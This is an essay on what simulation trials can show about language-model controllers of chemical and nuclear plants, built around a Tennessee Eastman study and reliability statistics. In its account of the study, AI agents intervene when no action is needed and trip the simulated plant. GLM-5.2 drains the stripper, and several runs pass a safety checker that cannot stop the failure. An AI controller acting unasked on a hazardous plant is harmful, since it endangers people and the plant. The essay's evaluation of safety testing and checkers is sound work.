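# What simulation and simulated control-room tests can and cannot show about autonomous control of industrial plants

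## How industrial plants are controlled and how a new controller is tested

An industrial control system consists of the sensors, computers, valves and people that keep a plant, such as a refinery, a chemical works or a nuclear reactor, within its operating limits. For decades, simple automatic controllers have handled most of the minute-to-minute control while operators in a control room supervise them. An autonomous controller is software that chooses and carries out control actions without a person approving each one. Companies usually test such software in two ways before letting it run a real plant. In a simulation trial, the controller runs against a computer model of the plant under a chosen scenario. In a control-room trial, people operate or supervise a simulated plant through a replica of its control room.

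A controller may do well in both kinds of test, keeping the simulated reactor below its pressure limit in every run and giving operators in the replica control room no trouble as they supervise it. The central question about putting autonomous controllers in charge of hazardous plants is what the plant's owner or a regulator may then conclude about the real reactor under conditions that nobody tried. The practical question that follows is how far mathematical proof, simple checking software and independent shutdown equipment can provide the missing assurance where trials cannot support a guarantee.

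### One disturbance, layer by layer

A change in the composition of a feed stream helps show what each layer of a control system does. Alhazmi (2026), in *Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes*, simulated such a change on the Tennessee Eastman process, a benchmark plant based on a real chemical process. The plant has a reactor, a condenser, a separator, a recycle compressor and a product stripper, with 41 measurements and 12 valves or other devices that a controller can adjust. When the feed composition shifts, the reactants no longer arrive in the proportions in which they react. The surplus gas circulates through the recycle loop and accumulates, raising the reactor pressure. *From Detection to Action* (2026) notes that the flows of energy and material in process plants are so tightly coupled that even a small disturbance can spread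 from one subsystem to another.

Feedback loops respond first. Each loop compares a measurement with its target value, the setpoint, and moves a valve to reduce the difference, or error. The usual kind, the PID controller, calculates the move from the present error, the accumulated error and the error's rate of change. This regulatory layer acts within seconds, according to *Machine Learning for Process Control of (Bio)Chemical Processes* (2023), and is very good at cancelling fast, small disturbances. But a loop that controls flow will keep the flow at its setpoint even when the mixture is wrong.

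Many plants run model predictive control (MPC) above the loops. An MPC program uses a model of the plant to predict its behaviour and calculates the moves that keep the prediction within the limits at the lowest cost. It sends the first move to the loops, then repeats the process with new measurements. MPC can handle a moderate change in the feed, but it can be relied on to respect the limits only while the model remains valid, and a large unmeasured change can make the model wrong.

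Above the MPC program, a real-time optimization layer recalculates the most profitable operating point and passes it down as a target. This layer does little to counter rising pressure, and it may leave less room for error because a plant is often most profitable when it runs close to a limit.

In one of Alhazmi's runs, the reactor-pressure alarm went off at 2.9 hours. From that point, operators have to deal with the problem. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) describes how operators piece together what is happening from alarms, trend charts, piping diagrams and written procedures, and look for a way to return to safe operation without triggering a shutdown. They may have to do this during an alarm flood, when one upset sets off more alarms than anyone can take in. HSE, the British workplace safety regulator,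 assumes that an operator will typically fail to take the correct action one time in ten, even in a well-designed system. It will accept a figure of one in a hundred if exceptional care has gone into the alarms, instructions and training.

If nobody corrects the imbalance, the pressure in the simulated plant reaches 3,000 kPa at about six hours and the plant trips. In a real plant, the safety instrumented system (SIS) carries out the trip. It has separate sensors, logic and valves that bring the plant to a safe state when a limit is approaching. Each of its functions is narrow and precisely defined. *Functional safety* (2008), the Bureau of Indian Standards' printing of the international guidance, gives the example of closing a named valve within 5 seconds when the pressure in a named vessel reaches 100 bar. Relief valves and emergency plans provide further protection if the SIS fails.

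The operators in this example had about three hours, which is generous. Alhazmi also set the plant up to trip. The baseline plant lacks two components of the published control strategy, one of which corrects the reactant composition directly. With both switched on, the same plant kept running through the same disturbance for the full 48 hours of the simulation.

### What an autonomous controller takes over

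An autonomous controller can enter this hierarchy at several levels. At a low level, a learned control law can replace an MPC program or the economic optimizer. It can also replace an operator's manual control of particular valves, as in Yokogawa's test on a distillation column in Japan. At a somewhat higher level, software can recognise a startup or an upset and carry out steps that engineers approved in advance. In Chemical Processing's *How Close Is the Chemical Industry to True Autonomy?*, Axel Lorenz, who runs process automation at Siemens and so has an interest in the matter, recommends starting with this kind of software.

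Alhazmi's controller is designed to do the operator's job. It is a large reasoning model, a language model that works through intermediate steps before it answers. An alarm or a periodic check triggers it, and it returns a diagnosis and one action. It can change a setpoint within limits, switch on a protective component, run an audited procedure, do nothing, or order a shutdown. It cannot move a valve directly, and the SIS stays in place whatever action it returns.

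The industry's current level of automation is hard to determine. Schneider Electric, which sells automation, surveyed 400 executives in energy and chemicals and put the sector at 3.52 on a scale from 0 to 5 devised by the consultancy ARC. At level 3, automation recognises defined abnormal conditions and corrects them within programmed limits; at level 5, the plant largely runs itself. The article that reports this figure also quotes Sundeep Ravande, whose company Innovapptive sells software to plants, saying that many of his customers still work with paper, binders and walkie-talkies. Both companies have something to sell, but an average of executives' survey answers deserves more caution than Ravande's account.

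Control is hardest in abnormal situations, when a disturbance carries the plant outside the conditions its designers planned for. The lower layers are designed for those planned conditions, and the SIS can respond only by stopping the plant. *OperAItor* (2026) points out that neither the ordinary control system nor the SIS necessarily determines which corrective action suits the fault. A driverless train can brake to a safe halt, but a chemical plant that stops loses production and must go through shutdown and startup, when process-safety incidents are concentrated. There is therefore good reason to keep the plant running if someone can work out what is wrong. At present this is the job of an operator, who may have lost some readiness to step in after long hours of watching automation succeed.

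Diagnosing a fault is a different kind of task from holding a pressure at its setpoint. Two of Alhazmi's failed runs show the difference. In one, a composition disturbance hit the plant at high production, and Claude Sonnet-5, on a low reasoning setting, misdiagnosed it as a sticking valve. Its corrections suited that diagnosis, and the stripper filled to its trip level. In the other, the control loops would have handled the disturbance on their own, but GLM-5.2 intervened and drained the stripper until the plant tripped. Every action in both runs had passed an automatic check.

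### The closed loop in symbols

To say precisely what a controller must achieve in such cases, engineers describe the plant by a differential equation. Let $x$ be the state of the plant, meaning the temperatures, pressures, quantities and compositions that, together with future inputs, determine what happens next. Let $u$ be the control actions and $d$ the disturbances. Then

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = f(x, u, d),$$

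where the function $f$ stands for the physics and chemistry: it gives the rate at which the state changes for any combination of state, action and disturbance. In Alhazmi's simulation $x$ has 50 components, $u$ has 12 and $d$ has 28.

The controller has no direct access to $x$. It receives measurements $y$, which cover part of the state and contain noise, and computes $u$ from them. That closes the loop: the action changes the state, the state changes the measurements, and the measurements change the next action. For a given controller, the starting state, the disturbances over time and the measurement noise then determine the whole future path $x(t)$. This path is a trajectory. (A language model adds one more ingredient. It samples its output at random, so two runs from the same start under the same disturbance and noise can still part ways.)

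A hard constraint is a limit on a plant variable that the plant must never cross, written as $g(x) \le 0$. For example, the reactor pressure $p$, in kPa, must not exceed 3000, so $g(x) = p - 3000$. Some variables have both a lower and an upper limit, such as the volume in the simulated reactor, which must stay between 2 and 24 cubic metres.

A guarantee that the controller respects the constraint is a claim about all trajectories:

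$$g(x(t)) \le 0 \quad \text{for every permitted start, every permitted disturbance and every time } t.$$

A trial produces one trajectory. If the pressure crosses the limit, the guarantee is false. If it does not, the trial has ruled out only that trajectory as a counterexample, and the pressure could still cross the limit on others.

Many possible conditions remain untested. Alhazmi ran each controller through 13 scenarios with three noise patterns apiece, 39 runs in all. If each of the 28 disturbance channels could only be fully on or fully off for a whole run, there would be $2^{28}$, or about 268 million, combinations (this figure is not from the study). Most of them would create absurd plant conditions, and nobody would want to test them all, but the count leaves out intermediate strengths, starting times and starting states. IEC (2004), the international body that writes electrical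 standards, says in its basic guide to functional safety that safety systems built from electronics and software are usually too complex to test all their possible behaviour, although testing remains essential.

A good test run is often evidence about conditions close to the ones tested, but this requires a separate argument that the plant and the controller respond smoothly to small changes. There is reason to doubt that they do when valves can reach the end of their travel or the software branches at a threshold.

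### How reliable a shutdown function must be

The simulated trip never fails, because it acts on the true state of the plant rather than on sensor readings. Real trip systems have sensors that drift and valves that stick, so the standards grade them by reliability. IEC 61508 defines four bands of required reliability for a safety function, called safety integrity levels (SILs). IEC 61511, the version for the process industries, uses the same four bands (IEC, 2003; revised 2016).

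| SIL | Probability of failure on demand | Risk reduction factor | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10 to 100 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 100 to 1,000 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 1,000 to 10,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10,000 to 100,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) reproduces the same failure bands directly from IEC 61508. The probability of failure on demand is the chance that a function does not work when needed, and it suits a trip that may go unused for years. By HSE's definition, a low-demand function acts no more than once a year. The hourly figure suits functions that act more often or all the time.

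Analysts must assume that ordinary control systems are much less reliable than safety systems. Unless an ordinary control system meets the safety standard, IEC does not allow them to assume a dangerous failure rate below 10⁻⁵ per hour, or roughly one failure in eleven years. The same rule applies to an autonomous controller in the ordinary control system. Its developer can accept that limit and rely on the SIS, or claim a lower dangerous failure rate and take on the obligations of a safety system. Alhazmi claims no SIL and no formal guarantee.

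The controller's quality matters even when a plant relies on the SIS. In an invented plant, the trip function fails once in 200 demands, which is within SIL 2. If the controller drives the pressure to the trip point once in ten years, the trip fails to catch it about once in 2,000 years. With a new controller that reaches the trip point once a year, the same shutdown equipment fails to catch it about once in 200 years. This calculation assumes that whatever caused the controller's error has left the trip function intact. That assumption fails if a faulty pressure sensor serves both. IEC therefore requires designers to assess such common causes of failure. Engineers combine such arguments in a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

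### The usual order of testing

Engineers test a new controller largely by replacing simulated parts with real ones. They start with simulation trials, in which everything is software. The next step can be a hardware-in-the-loop test, in which they connect the actual control computer to a simulator that supplies its sensor signals and receives its commands. This reveals timing and communication faults that a software-only trial can miss. A control-room trial then adds people, but the plant is still simulated.

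Advisory use is the first step that involves the real plant. The controller reads live data and recommends actions, and the operators decide whether to carry them out. In supervised operation, the controller acts by itself while operators watch and can take back control. Not all projects go through every step. In Chemical Processing's *What Does It Take to Deploy Autonomous Control in a Chemical Plant?*, Yokogawa describes starting in a simulator, then having operators apply the software's advice, and then moving to live control with fallback procedures. Henrik Hahn of the chemical company Evonik describes a similar path for its project with Siemens, in which new functions begin in "observe/advisory modes" and only later act on the plant, within defined safety boundaries.

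Advisory use gives limited evidence of how a controller would perform alone, because the operator can decline a bad recommendation. Declining it protects the plant but also prevents anyone from seeing what would have happened if the controller had acted on its own. The resulting record reflects the combined performance of the controller and the operator.

In simulation, engineers can test a controller against the worst disturbances they can think of, because they can push a simulated reactor to its pressure limit repeatedly using only computing time. They will not deliberately disturb the feed of a working reactor to test the software. The later steps therefore use the real plant but mostly under mild conditions, and the evidence for severe conditions, where a controller's mistakes matter most, comes largely from the simulator.

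## What a simulation trial does and what it establishes

An engineer can use a simulator to test different controllers against exactly the same severe plant disturbance. Alhazmi, who works for the Saudi chemical company SABIC, did this with language models acting as operators of the simulated Tennessee Eastman process. His main model kept the plant within its limits in all 39 runs. How much this result shows depends on how he chose the runs and which other controllers could also have passed them.

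### The plant and its shutdown limits

J. J. Downs and E. F. Vogel published the Tennessee Eastman process in 1993 as a problem for testing control methods. Its reaction gives off heat. Martin-Villalba, Urquia and Shao describe the plant in *Implementations of the Tennessee Eastman Process in Modelica* as nonlinear and open-loop unstable (it drifts away from its operating point unless a controller acts on it).

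The simulated plant has three shutdown limits besides those on reactor pressure and volume given earlier. The reactor temperature must stay below 175 °C, and the liquid volume must stay between 1 and 12 cubic metres in the separator and between 1 and 8 cubic metres in the stripper.

A fair comparison of two controllers needs a simulator that gives the same response each time. Bathelt, Ricker and Jelali (2015) report in *Revision of the Tennessee Eastman Process Model* that the original program stopped doing so as simulation software changed, and they published a corrected version. Alhazmi uses that version.

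### The 13 scenarios

In five of the scenarios, the basic control loops can handle the disturbance and the right response is to leave the plant alone. In another five, which Alhazmi calls safety-gap scenarios, the basic loops let the reactor pressure climb until the plant trips. Four of these involve an imbalance in the reactants, which occurs alone, with a second disturbance, in a milder form, or at high production. The fifth is a loss of feed at maximum production. The same loss of feed at normal production is one of the five scenarios that need no intervention, so a controller can't pass by learning one response to each fault. The last three scenarios require a change in product grade that the basic loops can't deliver, although the plant stays within its safety limits.

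Alhazmi set the severity of the disturbances before testing any language model on them. Each scenario had to behave as its class required under all three of its noise patterns, both with the basic loops and with a reference controller that has the two missing protective components switched on.

This selection procedure fixes part of the result in advance. Basic control stayed within limits in 24 of the 39 runs because the other 15 came from scenarios selected to make it fail. The figure doesn't measure how often basic control fails in a working plant, and a different mix of scenarios would have changed it. The scenarios for those 15 runs also had to be ones in which the reference controller succeeded. Selection did not depend on the language models' results, since Alhazmi developed the prompt on separate pilot scenarios and froze it before the main runs.

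### What happens in a run

The software calls the language model when a new alarm goes off and every two hours as a routine check, up to 12 times in a run. The software first turns the raw measurements into quantities an operator would want: the distance to each limit, the time left on the present trend, the valves that have run out of travel, and measurements that contradict each other. The language model can then try an action on a second simulator, which runs the normal plant model and has no information about the disturbance. It then picks one action and one diagnosis from a list of twelve diagnoses.

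The model can do nothing, adjust nine setpoints, or order a shutdown. It can also switch on the composition trims, which correct the mixture of reactants, or the override loops, which cut production as the plant approaches a limit. Finally, it can run four prepared procedures, which cut production by 25%, cut it by 50%, lower the pressure, or move the plant to its lowest stable production rate.

A checker then applies static limits to the action's permitted range, the size of the move, the time since the last one and the total number of actions. For setpoint changes and protective components, it also simulates the next six hours with and without the action. It rejects the action if the plant would trip only with the action, would trip more than six minutes earlier with it, or would lose too much of its pressure or temperature margin. After a rejection, the model receives the reasons and may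 revise its proposal once. An accepted action takes effect three minutes after the call.

In the feed-composition disturbance described earlier, the pressure alarm at 2.9 hours triggered the first call. The main model tested the composition trims on the second simulator and proposed them, and they were in effect at 2.95 hours. It later cut production and adjusted the reactor level, and the plant kept running until the end of the trial.

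A run counts as a success if the plant gets through 48 hours without a trip or an ordered shutdown. Lost production does not affect the score. In the safety-gap runs, the main model fed the plant about 19% less reactant than the reference controller, yet the average peak pressure was only slightly lower, at 2,774 kPa against 2,797 kPa. An operating company would care about the lower feed, which Alhazmi reports as a default that puts safety margin ahead of output.

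### The comparison

| Controller | Runs within limits, of 39 | Proposals rejected by static checks | Model cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic control loops | 24 | – | – |
| Reference controller | 39 | – | – |
| Claude Sonnet-5, high reasoning effort (main model) | 39 | 3 | $2.32 |
| Claude Sonnet-5, low reasoning effort | 38 | 10 | $1.31 |
| GLM-5.2 | 37 | 27 | $0.67 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 39 | 13 | $0.07 |

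Every controller met the same scenarios with the same noise, so each run has a counterpart. The main model and basic control had different outcomes in 15 pairs, and the model did better in all of them. If each of these pairs were a coin toss, the chance of so one-sided a result would be

$$2 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{15} \approx 0.00006,$$

which is the p-value in the study. It makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The three runs of a scenario differ only in measurement noise, so the 15 pairs are really five situations seen three times each. Counting each situation once gives $2 \times (1/2)^5$, or about 0.06 (this calculation is not in the study). And nobody needed a significance test to learn that basic control would lose in scenarios chosen because it trips in them. The useful finding is the plain one: in five situations where basic control reliably trips the plant, the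 main model kept it running.

But a much simpler controller, given the same information and the same checker, matched the main model at keeping the plant within limits. It was a fixed rule table that Alhazmi wrote from general alarm-response practice. It cuts production when the pressure becomes critical, switches on the protective components when alarms persist, and adjusts the matching setpoint when a level alarm goes off. Alhazmi acknowledges that the safety-gap scenarios can be solved by switching on components that the baseline leaves off.

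His case for the language model therefore rests on diagnosis. The main model named the right cause in all 15 safety-gap runs and the rule table in only 2. The rule table reacts to alarm thresholds and doesn't attempt a diagnosis, so this difference is less impressive than it sounds. The scoring was also generous to the models, because a run counted as correct if any of its diagnoses matched. Accuracy was lower when only the final diagnosis counted. A correct diagnosis might still matter when the generic responses fail, but the 13 scenarios can't show whether it would, because they include no fault outside the prepared components and procedures.

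### The three trips

Three of the 156 runs across the four model configurations ended in a trip. In the first of these, Sonnet-5 at low effort mistook a reactant imbalance for a sticking valve. At high effort, with the same scenario and the same noise, it found the imbalance, switched on the trims and cut production in stages to make room for the coming shift in vessel levels. Alhazmi attributes the difference to reasoning effort, which is plausible, but the evidence is a single pair of runs. Repeating the noise pattern does not fix the model's own random sampling, so a second attempt at low effort might have gone well.

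GLM-5.2 caused the other two. One is the run in which it drained the stripper although the basic loops needed no help. It diagnosed a compound fault when no limit was near, switched on both protective components, cut production and moved setpoints, and the plant tripped at 16.5 hours. In the other, it correctly diagnosed a composition upset and switched on the trims, but then dropped that diagnosis and began correcting for a loss of feed that had not happened. The stripper filled to its upper limit.

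That last trip probably happened in a grade-change scenario, since the study describes only one failed safety-gap run, and that run used Sonnet-5. (The highest p-value among the study's comparisons with basic control, 0.002, also fits this reading.) If so, both of GLM-5.2's trips came in scenarios where the basic loops would have stayed within limits by themselves.

All three trips were at the stripper, although under basic control the plant trips on reactor pressure in the safety-gap scenarios. The models dealt with the reactor but lost control of the stripper, which is further downstream. In *OperAItor*, which tested language-model agents on a simulated acetone plant, an agent responded to a leaking drum by lowering the drum's level setpoint, which drew off still more liquid. The plant tripped after about 23 minutes; without an agent, it would have lasted about 46.

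In the five scenarios that called for no intervention, a model intervened anyway in 42 of 60 runs across the four configurations. Only one of the 42 ended in a trip, so Alhazmi concludes that unnecessary action is usually inconsequential. Whether a plant could tolerate it depends on how common mild disturbances are relative to severe ones. If a hypothetical plant had 60 mild disturbances for every severe one, a controller that tripped the plant in one of every 60 mild cases would cause as many trips as it could ever prevent. One trip is far too little evidence to estimate the real rate, but it is enough to make unnecessary interventions a concern.

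### Removing the checker

The checker could in principle have produced the good results by rejecting bad proposals until one was safe. To test this, Alhazmi repeated the main model's 39 runs without the forward-simulation veto, and then again with no checker at all. All 78 runs stayed within limits. In the original runs, the veto had rejected no proposals and the static checks had rejected three, each at or just beyond a limit.

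This answers his question by showing that the main model's success did not depend on the checker, but it leaves open whether the checker would stop a dangerous action. Removing the checker could hardly change a run in which it had rejected nothing. The repeat runs also may not have been new attempts, because the software stores each answer from the model and reuses it when the same request comes up. In the three cases with a rejected proposal, the run without a checker applied the original proposal.

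Alhazmi nevertheless describes the checker as an independent protection layer. The runs that put it under some strain are less reassuring. The checker examines one action at a time, and every action that led to the three trips had either passed it or been outside what it examines. The same test on GLM-5.2 would have been more informative, because the static checks rejected 27 of that model's proposals and some of those rejections may have prevented trips.

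*OperAItor* reports more varied results. The plant stopped in 18 of its 20 fault scenarios when no agent intervened. With GPT-5 nano making repeated decisions, it stopped 9 times without a checker, 5 times with either a simulation of the consequences or a set of fixed rules, and 11 times with a second call to the same model as a judge. For the small model Llama 3.2 3B, the fixed rules cut the stops from 13 to 7, while Mistral 7B had 7 stops whatever the checker. Each combination ran only once per scenario, and some also differed in how the agent planned, so the smaller differences may mean nothing. Still, the results make it hard to generalise from one model whose performance did not depend on its checker.

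The study also tested its rules on 20 deliberately wrong proposals, which the ablation could not do. The rules blocked 12, including four attempts to bypass a protective function and six requests for emergency cooling or reactor venting that lacked the required evidence.

### A narrower trial with more runs

In *Agentic Physical AI Toward a Domain-Specific Foundation Model for Energy Systems*, Lee, Roy and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model to move the control rods of a simulated pressurised-water reactor. The model receives the current power and a target power, and returns six numbers that specify the positions, timing and speed of the rods. The simulator carries out the command and compares the final power with the target.

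Each version of the model went through 2,000 test runs. After training on 1,000 examples, the model came within 1% of the target in 6% of runs; after 100,000 examples, it did so in 92%. With a tolerance of 5%, the success rate reached 97.4%. Testing with 2,000 runs gives a much more precise success rate than testing with 39, but the rate applies to a narrow task, because every run began with the rods in the same position and the plant in its normal state, with no faults.

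Lee and colleagues describe these as closed-loop tests, but the model issues one command and sees no measurement afterwards, so the runs can't show whether it would notice and correct a mistake. The score also depends only on the final power, so a run could pass after overshooting on the way. In the abstract, Lee and colleagues present the model as one component within a system of monitoring and other defences, and say the work does not yet deal with sensor faults or abnormal operation.

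### What such runs establish

A simulation trial can show that a failure is possible. GLM-5.2 tripped the simulated plant in response to a disturbance that required no action. That failure disproves the claim that this controller always keeps the simulated plant within limits, however many later runs succeed. Someone still has to check that the failure occurred in the simulated plant rather than in the simulator's calculations. *OperAItor* counts a run as a plant stop when the simulator can't solve its equations, but its records distinguish these cases from other plant stops.

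Simulation can also help determine whether a situation was recoverable, and therefore whether the controller is to blame for a failure. The reference controller's success in the safety-gap scenarios proves that recovery was possible. In four of the *OperAItor* scenarios, all with a loss of condenser cooling, none of the single actions tried could keep the plant within its safe range. A stop in one of those scenarios is only weak evidence against the agent, although a sequence of actions might have worked.

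Simulation is probably best suited to comparing controllers. An error in the simulator may affect two controllers similarly, so their ranking can be right even if their individual scores are wrong. In *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control*, Brandner and Lucia (2025) compared two kinds of learned controller on a simulated polymerization reactor, using 50 batches with starting conditions from outside the training set. The controllers that could only adjust the settings of an engineer's operating recipe never broke a constraint. The best controller with direct command of the feed and water temperatures broke a constraint in 1.54% of the recorded states. This result is solid for those controllers but is weaker evidence about the two methods in general, because another team might have tuned the direct controllers better. However, Brandner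 and Lucia did train 288 direct controllers, of which only 58 finished every batch.

Simulation can also confirm that engineers have fixed a known fault. In one grade-change scenario, Alhazmi's main model took no action in any of the three runs, and the product ended 13.6 percentage points away from its target composition. The summary it received gave the distance to every safety limit but listed the product target only as a number beside the measured value. He added a line stating the difference between the two. The model then corrected the grade in all nine grade-change runs, the average error fell from 4.8 to 0.3 points, and the safety results stayed the same. He tested the remedy on the runs that had exposed the fault, so the test does not show whether other shortfalls go unnoticed for the same reason.

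The records of a failed run show how the failure happened. A simulator keeps the true state of the plant at every step, which real instruments cannot do, and the model's stored answers show its diagnosis at the time. Alhazmi used these records to trace a full stripper back to the moment when GLM-5.2 abandoned a correct diagnosis. Engineers can watch for this behaviour in a real control room even if the simulator had the exact levels and times wrong.

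### The study's own limits and the lack of a replication

Alhazmi acknowledges that he tested only in simulation, on one process, and that he knows of no published study measuring how well this kind of control carries over to a real plant. He did not compare the models with human operators, although the models were doing the operators' job. He claims no formal guarantee, and he notes that the second simulator sometimes predicted that an action was safe when that action later contributed to a trip. Even if the thirty-nine clean runs were a random sample of what a plant will meet, they would be compatible with a failure rate of several per cent.

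No one seems to have replied to the study or independently replicated it so far. A replication would be cheap, since the code, prompts and scenarios are public and all 39 runs with DeepSeek-V4-Flash cost about $2.80. It would also show whether the models make the same decisions when asked again. Alhazmi did not test this, although anyone can replay the stored answers and get identical results.

The closest related studies address somewhat different questions. Schall's *Safe integration of Large Language Models into industrial process control* also uses the Tennessee Eastman process, but keeps the language models in an advisory role behind deterministic checks. *OperAItor*, like Alhazmi, gives its agents authority to act, but on a different plant.

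Both studies with acting agents are lenient about time. Alhazmi counts every action as taking three minutes of plant time, however long the model takes, and *OperAItor* stops the plant's clock while the agent and the checker work. In *OperAItor*, Mistral 7B with the simulation-based checker averaged 405 seconds per decision on the researchers' hardware. When the pump that returns liquid to the distillation column fails, the plant trips after about 414 seconds. If the clock had kept running, an average decision would have come at about the time of the trip, even with no time allowed for detecting the fault.

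## How many failure-free runs a reliability claim needs

A controller that trips the plant in one run out of a hundred has about a two-in-three chance of getting through 39 runs without a trip. Alhazmi's 39 failure-free runs therefore don't show whether the controller is excellent or fails fairly often. A short calculation gives the highest failure probability that is still plausible after a given number of failure-free runs, and the number of runs needed to support a stronger claim.

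### The bound for a clean record

Suppose that every run fails with the same probability $p$ and that the outcome of one run has no effect on the others. The chance that $n$ runs all succeed is $(1-p)^n$, which gets smaller as $p$ gets larger. The 95% upper bound on $p$ is the value at which this chance has fallen to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad\text{so}\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

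The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For 99% confidence, 0.01 replaces 0.05 and 4.6 replaces 3. At 95% confidence, if the true failure probability were above the bound, this many runs would all succeed less than 5% of the time. This is a weaker claim than a 95% probability that $p$ lies below the bound, which would also depend on beliefs about the controller before the tests.

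For 39 runs the bound is 7.4%, so the results are compatible with a controller that trips the plant in one run out of 14. Even this figure is generous, because the three runs of each scenario are hardly independent. Counting each of the 13 scenarios once raises the bound to 20.6%, or about one run in five. (Neither figure comes from the study.)

### Which failure probability the bound describes

Neither number describes a real plant, where a controller's failure probability is an average over the situations it meets, weighted by how often each one occurs. These weights are called the operational profile. The bound applies to service only if the test runs are random draws from that profile, but Alhazmi chose his scenarios to represent three kinds of situation. If most upsets at a plant resembled just one of the 13 scenarios, only three of his runs would be relevant, and the bound would be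 63%. For a fault unlike any of the 13, the calculation gives no bound.

Test inputs used to estimate reliability must be realistic and must also occur in the proportions expected in operation. In *Reliability estimation from appropriate testing of plant protection software*, a study of software that shuts down nuclear plants, May, Hughes and Lunn (1995) point out that a plant model can be unsuitable for estimating reliability even if the real plant could have produced the same inputs.

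*Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2016) shows how much a reliability bound can worsen when testers misjudge how often each class of event occurs. In its example, a protection system passes 3,000 tests spread over five classes of event, which gives a 95% confidence bound of about 1 in 1,000 on the probability of failure per demand. The rarest class received only 6 of the tests because the testers expected it to make up 0.2% of events. Six clean tests can't rule out a failure probability of 39% within that class. If the class actually makes up 10.2% of events, the bound for the whole system rises to about 4% (10.2% of 39%), which is 40 times worse.

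The remedy is to test the rare classes more. With 300 more tests on the rarest class, the worst case is about 2.2 in 1,000. With 300 more on every class, which increases the total number of tests by half, the original bound still holds for any error of up to ten percentage points in the frequency of a class. This amount of extra testing is manageable, but it covers only the classes of event that somebody has listed.

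### From a target to a number of runs

Setting $p$ in advance and solving for $n$ gives the number of failure-free runs a claim needs. At 95% confidence, a claimed probability of failure on demand of 1 in 1,000 needs about 3,000 runs, and 1 in 10,000 needs about 30,000. For a controller that operates continuously, the equivalent rule is that $T$ hours without failure support a failure rate of at most $3/T$ per hour. A claim of 10⁻⁵ per hour therefore needs 300,000 hours, or about 34 years, and a claim of 10⁻⁷ per hour needs about 3,400 years.

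The first of these rates is the lowest dangerous failure rate that IEC lets anyone assume for an ordinary control system. Plant trials are far too short to support a rate that low. Yokogawa's test on a Japanese distillation column, for example, lasted 35 days. A test of that length without a failure supports a claim of at most about 3.6 × 10⁻³ failures per hour, so it can't rule out a controller that fails every 12 days on average.

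An annex to IEC 61508 contains a table based on the same calculation, which Daniels and Tudor reproduce. (The years below are added, and the table as they print it gives the hours for SIL 1 at 99% confidence as ten times too low, presumably a misprint.)

| Level | Failure-free demands, 95% confidence | Failure-free demands, 99% confidence | Failure-free hours, 95% confidence | The same in years |
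|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 300 | 460 | 3 million | 340 |
| SIL 2 | 3,000 | 4,600 | 30 million | 3,400 |
| SIL 3 | 30,000 | 46,000 | 300 million | 34,000 |
| SIL 4 | 300,000 | 460,000 | 3 billion | 340,000 |

These figures apply to the strictest end of each band. For example, 300 demands without a failure support a failure probability below 1 in 100, but SIL 1 begins at 1 in 10, which takes only about 30.

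The standard recommends statistical testing of software, most strongly at SIL 4, where the required number of tests is least practicable. It also states that demonstrating very high reliability this way is very difficult. Bishop and Povyakalo list its conditions for low-demand functions: the tests follow the operational distribution, they are independent with respect to the cause of failure, the testers can reliably detect a failure, there are more than 100 tests, and none fails.

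Littlewood and Strigini argue in *Software Reliability and Dependability* that software failure calls for a probability, because nobody knows which conditions will arise next or which of them will trigger a fault. They are answering some engineers' objection to the whole method, which is that software does not wear out and gives the same result under exactly the same conditions, so it is simply right or wrong. Their answer seems right, and the objection does not apply to a language model that samples its output at random, since its output can vary under the same conditions.

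Daniels and Tudor object, more convincingly, that the failure probability is rarely the same in every run. They imagine a program that works perfectly 65,535 times and then fails on the next execution because a counter overflows. They also point out that running a million copies for an hour each is no evidence that one copy will run for two hours. Both points apply to simulation trials. If each run lasts 48 hours and starts from a fresh state, no number of runs can reveal a fault that takes a month of continuous operation to develop.

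### Butler and Finelli's argument

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by NASA engineers Butler and Finelli, makes the classic case against proving very high reliability by testing. It considers a system with a 10⁻⁹ probability of failing during a ten-hour mission, a level typical of requirements for aircraft. A single copy of such a system would run for an average of 1.14 million years before failing. With 10,000 copies running at once, testers would still wait an average of 114 years for the first failure. The paper then examines two ways to reduce the testing needed.

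In one approach, testers run the program until it fails, repair the fault and carry on, and a reliability-growth model extrapolates from the lengthening gaps between failures. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment, in which a program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. Assuming the trend would continue indefinitely, they calculated that testers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. For five other programs, the same calculation gave between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

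Testers tend to find the frequent faults first, so the remaining faults take longer to find, and removing each one improves the program less. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, show this effect in a military-style command and control system. Between its 40th and 130th failures, the total testing time grew nearly twelvefold, while the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. They also cite data on large IBM systems in which about a third of the faults would each have appeared roughly once in 5,000 years of running. For safety systems, a further problem is that the most recent repair may have introduced a serious fault, and earlier progress can't rule that out.

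The other way is to have separate teams write several versions of the program and use the majority output. If each of three versions fails on one input in a million, and they fail independently, two will fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. At one input per second, that is about 10⁻⁸ failures per hour. Without independence, according to Butler and Finelli, the rate could be anywhere from zero to about 10⁻² per hour, so the reliability claim depends on that assumption.

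Testing the assumption that versions fail independently is as hard as testing the system. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours and two versions fail together once in 10 million hours, far more often than independence would imply. A hundred years of testing would probably show no joint failure, and the testers would be tempted to conclude that the versions were independent.

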